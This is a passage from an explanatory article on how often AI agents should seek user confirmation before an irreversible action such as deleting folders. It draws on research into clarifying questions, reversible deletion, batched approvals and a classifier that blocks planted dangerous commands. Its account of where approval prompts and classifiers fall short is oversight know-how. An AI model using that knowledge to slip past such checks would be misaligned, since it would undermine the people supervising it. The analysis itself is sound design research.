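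Other studies find similar curves. In *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model told that its user was very busy asked 124 questions over 300 trials, and asking raised its score by 16.7 points. When told that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that raising the limit on questions increased a small model's success rate from about 15 percent to over 21 percent, after which it levelled off or fell. They suggest that the extra exchanges distracted the agent.

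The choice of questions can matter more than the number. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (*Asking What Matters*, 2026) trained a small model to ask software users relevant questions that they could answer. With an average of 3.0 questions, it helped a coding agent solve 36.8 percent of incompletely described tasks, while GPT-5 needed 5.1 questions to reach 35.6 percent. Without questions, the agent solved 22.4 percent. Many agents ask about the wrong things. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, only 24 percent of 609 questions were about something the user had left out, while 53 percent were about something the user had already stated and the rest had nothing to do with the requirements.

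Agents can also ask too few questions. On a shopping task in Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues' study, users held back about seven requirements on average, and agents with no limit on questions discovered only 31 percent of them.

All of these results come from simulated users, and the scores are averages over tasks that were usually missing information. If a benchmark marked each of the 100,000 folders right or wrong, an agent that never asked would score 99.79 percent, even though asking every time reduces the total loss by more than half.

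### Cheaper, reversible and batched checks

Making deletion reversible changes the comparison more than any choice of query rule. Suppose the system keeps deleted folders for 30 days, nine in ten owners who still need a deleted folder notice in time, and restoring it loses only 5. The average loss from a wrongful deletion then falls from 1000 to about 105. Never asking loses about 22,000 over the whole stream, plus the disk space, and asking every time is worthwhile only if the blind spot exceeds 4.7 percent of decisions. If someone reads the requests to restore folders, they also serve as audits without any extra sampling. About ten requests would come from the blind spot for every 5,600 folders deleted.

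*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, recommends that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone. Reviewers could then focus mostly on actions that can't. A designer can also confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

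Batching reduces the number of interruptions. If the agent sends the owner lists of 50 folders and checking each list costs 5, the cost per folder is 0.1. Asking about everything then costs 10,000, which is worthwhile even if the owner notices only one in twenty of the needed folders. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval but only 3 percent of single permission prompts. This suggests that people examine plans more closely, though plans may just contain more to disagree with. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show only one line of raw command, which gives a reviewer little to judge by.

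An automated check leads to even fewer unnecessary questions. In Anthropic's test, a classifier blocked 89 percent of the planted commands. It stopped 800 that testers had approved and missed only 6 that testers stopped, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked to just under 90 percent. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and a classifier that judged folders by name would share the agent's blind spot.

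Batched answers arrive later, and some lose their value by then. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave agents missing information at different points in a task. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78 percent of tasks, compared with 40 percent if they never learned it. By 70 percent of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped. In code repair, learning a missing constraint 90 percent of the way through still raised the success rate from 56 to 68 percent. Deleting a folder can usually wait for a weekly list, since the agent can clear other folders in the meantime and the delay only uses disk space.
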